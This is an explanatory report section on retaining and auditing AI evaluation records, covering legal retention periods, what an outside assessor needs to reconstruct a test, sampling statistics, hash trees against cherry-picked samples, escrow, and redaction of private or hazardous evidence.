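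California's rule is narrower. Under the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer that redacts a safety document it must publish has to describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

For comparison, the last row of the table shows AS 1215, the documentation standard for financial audits set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audits in the United States.

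| Rule | Records | Minimum period | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 | Technical and quality-management documentation, certification decisions, declaration of conformity | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs | A period suited to the system's purpose, at least 6 months | Same dates |
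| EU Code, Measure 10.1 | Detailed descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards | 10 years after the model goes on the market | Applies to signatories |
| EU Code, Measure 9.4 | Information about serious incidents | 5 years from the incident or the document, whichever is later | Applies to signatories |
| California SB 53 | Unredacted versions of published documents | 5 years | In force |
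| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Safety protocol; test details that would let others repeat the tests | As long as the developer deploys the model, plus 5 years | Amended since; starts January 2027 |
| PCAOB AS 1215 | A financial auditor's working papers | 7 years after the audit report | In force |

The RAISE row describes the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, so a developer should check the amended text before relying on the longer period.

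### Logs that expire before the dispute

None of these rules clearly applies to the claims-handling vendor. The AI Act's high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not the handling of home and motor claims, and the vendor doesn't develop frontier models. Its customers therefore have to write a retention period into the contract. Even a high-risk system escapes the new duties if it was on the market before they start, until its design changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

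*AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, calls the six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. A buyer looking for a simple rule may treat that minimum as the normal period.

Suppose the insurance company's agent proposes to refuse a valid claim on 15 January 2027, and the company deletes the log in mid-July. In 2028, the policyholder's lawyer asks whether a person confirmed the refusal, as the release approval required. The approval is still in the transparency log, but the company can no longer show who looked at the case, what they saw, or which version of the hosted model answered. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that an organisational chart isn't evidence of human oversight. A company needs to be able to name the reviewer, show what authority that person had, and produce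 a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

Disputes over injuries can arise much later. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers defective products, including software, that go on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. This right normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, but according to the European Parliament's summary, it lasts 25 years for injuries whose symptoms are slow to emerge. The directive doesn't cover the money a policyholder loses through a wrongful refusal, but it could cover a patient whose tumour an AI tool missed. If the tool made that mistake in March 2029 and the patient found out in 2031, she could sue until 2034. Unless another law required the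 hospital to keep the logs longer, it could have deleted them in September 2029.

Missing records can hurt the supplier as well as the patient. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it has. A supplier that deleted its logs years earlier may avoid that presumption, since it has nothing to disclose. But a court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The supplier needs evidence to rebut this presumption, and the deleted logs may have been its best evidence.

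Regulators also have longer than six months to act. The European Union gave the AI Office five years to fine suppliers of the systems it supervises, counted from the day of the infringement or, if it continues, from the day it stops.

The ten-year rules have gaps too. Measure 10.1 of the EU Code requires a detailed description of each evaluation and its results, but it doesn't expressly require the company to keep the raw outputs. The company must also keep track of its key decisions, but the Measure sets no period for those records and lets the company compile them when the AI Office asks. The company may then have to reconstruct a decision years after making it. The European Commission's text of the Code describes this danger for incidents, where relevant information is often dispersed and may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the company learns of the incident.

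Another problem is that the ten years run from the date the product goes on the market. If a supplier repeats a test in the seventh year of sales, the rule protects the new results for only three years. It makes more sense to count from the last day anyone uses the component:

keep until = last day of use + longest time allowed for a claim + time to resolve it

In England, a company generally has six years to sue over a broken contract. If customers stop using version 4.2 in January 2027, the last such claim could arrive in January 2033 and take two or three more years to resolve. The vendor could keep its test records for ten years from release, until November 2036.

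Storage costs are seldom a good reason to keep fewer records. If the logs take up 10 megabytes per insurance claim, including photographs, 50,000 claims a year will fill 500 gigabytes. An ordinary cloud service would store that for about $10 a month.

### What an outsider must be able to reconstruct

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded documents as an investigation approached. The US auditing standard AS 1215 now requires audit papers to let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The papers must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

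A folder of 40,000 unlabelled files could fail this test even if it contained everything. A tidy report could also fail if it left out the reasoning, because under AS 1215 a spoken explanation can clarify the papers but can't replace them. Auditors must also keep what they found that contradicts their conclusion on a significant issue. In 2024 the PCAOB cut the deadline for assembling the final file from 45 days after they issue their report to 14. After that, they may not delete anything, and they must record who made each addition, when and why.

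No comparable standard binds people who evaluate AI, but the same test works well for their evaluations. For example, an assessor in 2031 who has never met anyone from the vendor might want to know whether the October result was sound. The table lists what she would need.

| Record | In the October test | What she couldn't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Component hashes and version names | Agent build, filter 2.3, the laboratory's name for its model | Which components the vendor tested |
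| Prompts | Standing instructions version 17; all 2,000 insurance claims | Whether the instructions gave away any answers |
| Settings | One attempt per case; temperature; time limits | Whether retries hid errors |
| Tools | The policy database as it was that week | What information the agent could see |
| Scoring rules and code | The $500 rule and the program that applied it | Whether the program matched the written rule |
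| Raw outputs | Each proposal in full | Whether the scores were right |
| Failed and discarded runs | A run that stopped at case 812, with the error message | Whether the vendor chose the best of several runs |
| Reviewers | Who scored each case, and where they disagreed | Whether the agent's own developers judged it |
| Changes | Old and new scores, with dates and reasons | Whether someone changed a score after seeing the total |

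Suppliers will find discarded runs the hardest records to keep, because they look worthless. A run that stopped when a server crashed may in fact be worthless, but if the supplier deletes it, the assessor can't tell whether it crashed or the supplier stopped it after seeing two serious errors.

She also needs some records of how people worked, because Kim and colleagues define assurance as covering process as well as results. For the October test, these could include the scorers' training notes and the messages in which they settled doubtful cases.

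### What five random samples can show

An outsider rarely receives all of this. Measure 7.3 of the EU Code requires a company to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must also provide any *trajectories* (step-by-step records of a model's work) that materially affect its understanding of a risk. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

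Five samples are enough to check what kind of test it was. Someone reading five cases from October could see whether the insurance claims look real, what the agent was given, and how the scorers applied the $500 rule. They would also see faults that affect nearly every case. For example, in a test of whether a model can help to make a weapon, all five trajectories might end early because a software tool was broken. The model's low score would then be very weak evidence about its abilities.

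Rarer faults will usually escape. If a fault affects a share p of the outputs, the chance that a random sample of five includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)⁵

The table compares this with larger samples.

| Share of outputs with the fault | 5 samples | 60 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 45% | 95% |
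| 0.1% | 0.5% | 6% | 26% |

If all five samples look fine, the reader can be 95% confident only that no fault affects more than about 45% of the outputs. The vendor found one serious error in 2,000 cases, and a sample of five would include it only once in 400 attempts. The AI Office therefore can't use the minimum sample to confirm a low error rate, and should ask for more samples whenever a release decision depends on the error rate being low.

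A reader also cannot tell from five outputs whether the company chose them at random or drew several sets and sent the most flattering. To prevent this, the company can build a hash tree from all its outputs and give the reader the root. The reader then picks the case numbers, and the company provides those outputs with proof that they belong to the tree. Once it has shared the root, the company cannot replace a bad output with a better one, although it could still have built the tree from its best run.

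### Records that strangers can open

ISO 15489, the international standard for records management, lists four qualities of a good record. An authentic record is what it is said to be, and a reliable one gives a full and accurate account. A record has integrity if nobody has altered it without permission, and it is usable if people can find, open and interpret it. Receipts and timestamps help with authenticity and integrity, but an unaltered file may still be inaccurate or unreadable.

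ISO 14721 focuses on keeping records readable. It describes a type of archive called the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), which space agencies developed because scientists need to read data from old missions. The people running such an archive decide who its future readers will be and what they are likely to know. With each file, they store whatever those readers need to understand it without asking the people who made it. The vendor's future readers are assessors, lawyers and other companies' engineers. None of them will know that "SE2" in a scoring sheet means an overpayment of more than $500, so the archive needs a list of such codes and their meanings.

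Each case also needs an identifier that stays the same in the test file, the raw output and the scoring sheet. If someone sorts a spreadsheet and renumbers the rows, "case 812" may refer to a different policyholder's burst pipe. Each figure in the release claim should be traceable to the files behind it. A reader who doubts the 0.05%, for example, should be able to go from that number to the scoring sheet, then to the one case with a serious error, then to what the agent wrote.

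Structured text files are better than screenshots because software can search them and repeat any counts. Machine-readable records are also starting to matter under EU law. The amended Article 77 of the AI Act allows authorities that protect fundamental rights to obtain documentation in "accessible language and machine-readable format" when they need it for their work.

Rerunning a test requires the scoring software as well as the test cases. The EU Code defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results with the same data, techniques, code and conditions. The vendor should therefore save the scoring program with the exact versions of the other software the program uses, packaged to run without downloading anything, because the download sites may be gone in ten years.

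The vendor can't package the hosted model, and once the laboratory retires it, outsiders can no longer repeat the October test. The raw outputs are therefore the most valuable part of the archive, because an assessor can rescore them without the model. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but this doesn't give a customer's assessor the right to run an old model.

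An easy way to check an archive is to have someone outside the team recalculate the error rate from it once a year, without help. If they have to ask an engineer a question, the vendor should write down the answer before the engineer leaves.

### When the supplier fails or withdraws the model

The vendor might go bankrupt in 2029 with seven years left in its retention period. Its cloud provider will eventually stop storing files that nobody pays for, and the person winding up the company has to raise money for creditors, not preserve test logs. For high-risk systems, Article 18 of the EU AI Act leaves each member state to decide how the documentation stays available if the supplier goes bankrupt or closes. A buyer whose supplier isn't subject to Article 18 has to make its own arrangements for keeping the records available.

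The usual arrangement for software is *escrow*, in which an independent company stores a copy and releases it to the customer under agreed conditions. The claims-handling vendor could deposit its evaluation file with every release. The contract should give the buyer access if the vendor becomes insolvent, shuts down or misses a deposit, and give an assessor access if the vendor or the laboratory withdraws the model during a dispute.

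If the vendor encrypts the deposit, the key must also remain available after the vendor is gone. The vendor can divide the key into three parts, any two of which are enough to open the archive, and give one each to the escrow company and an assessor. The two could then open the archive together without the vendor, but neither could open it alone. Someone should also try opening the deposit on the day it arrives, because an escrow company may confirm that it received 40 gigabytes without checking that the scoring sheets are included.

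The laboratory is unlikely to put a valuable model in escrow for one insurance company. The vendor can still deposit what it received from the laboratory, including the system card as it was in October, the notices of changes, and the version name returned with each answer.

Other suppliers have an interest in these arrangements too. Under the product liability directive, an injured person can claim from the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. If one of them no longer exists, the other may need the defunct company's records to defend itself.

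### Private, secret and dangerous evidence

The October test file describes 2,000 people's burglaries, floods and car accidents. EU data protection law forbids an organisation from keeping personal data longer than it needs to, and the six-month rule for logs doesn't apply where that law provides otherwise. The vendor therefore can't justify keeping every name for ten years just because an assessor might want it.

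The strictest rule applies to sensitive information, such as ethnicity or health, that a supplier uses to look for bias in a high-risk system. Under Article 4a, which the European Union added in the July amendments, the supplier must keep other parties from accessing this data and must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An assessor therefore may not get to see the original data before it is deleted, and can't repeat the test on it afterwards. The supplier can keep the testing code, the totals and its required record of why it needed the data. An assessor could also give the supplier code to run and receive only the totals.

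For most other evidence, the vendor can make a redacted copy and seal the original. The two have different hashes, so a reader of the redacted copy can't normally tell whether the vendor made any changes besides the redactions. To avoid this problem, the vendor can hash each field of a case separately, together with a long random string, and build a hash tree from the results. When it later removes a policyholder's name, it leaves the hash of that field in place. The reader can then confirm that all the other fields are unchanged.

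Different readers need different amounts:

| Reader | Access |
|---|---|
| Public | Release claim, results, and a list of what the vendor has withheld and why |
| Buyer or insurer | Also the scoring rules, the run history and redacted cases |
| Assessor | All cases and outputs, on a computer the vendor controls |
| Court or regulator | The sealed original, where the law gives it that power |

Trade secrets rarely justify keeping no record. The product liability directive requires that courts be able to keep a trade secret confidential when a company discloses it as evidence. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets but requires them to keep the unredacted text. It doesn't give customers or assessors a right to read that text.

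If a model correctly answers a test question about biological weapons, a leaked transcript could help an attacker. The developer can keep such answers on a computer with no network connection, let vetted specialists rescore them there, and release only the scores and general topics. If the developer decides that even this is too risky and destroys the answers, later readers will have to trust the specialists' scores. The specialists should therefore write down how they reached each score, in as much detail as is safe, before the developer destroys the answers.

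The vendor and its customers should agree on deletion dates in advance, because deleting a file after a complaint looks like concealment. They might agree to delete names and photographs after two years, the rest of each case after six, and scores and code after ten. If a dispute arises, the vendor should suspend deletion of the records it concerns. For each deletion, the vendor should record what it deleted, which rule applied and who approved it. If the vendor encrypts each policyholder's file with a separate key, it can destroy the key to make all copies of that file unreadable, including backups.

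On that schedule, an outsider in 2034 could recalculate the error rate from the scores but could no longer check whether any score was right. If the vendor wants anyone to rely on the scores by then, it should have an assessor rescore the cases before the first deletion date.
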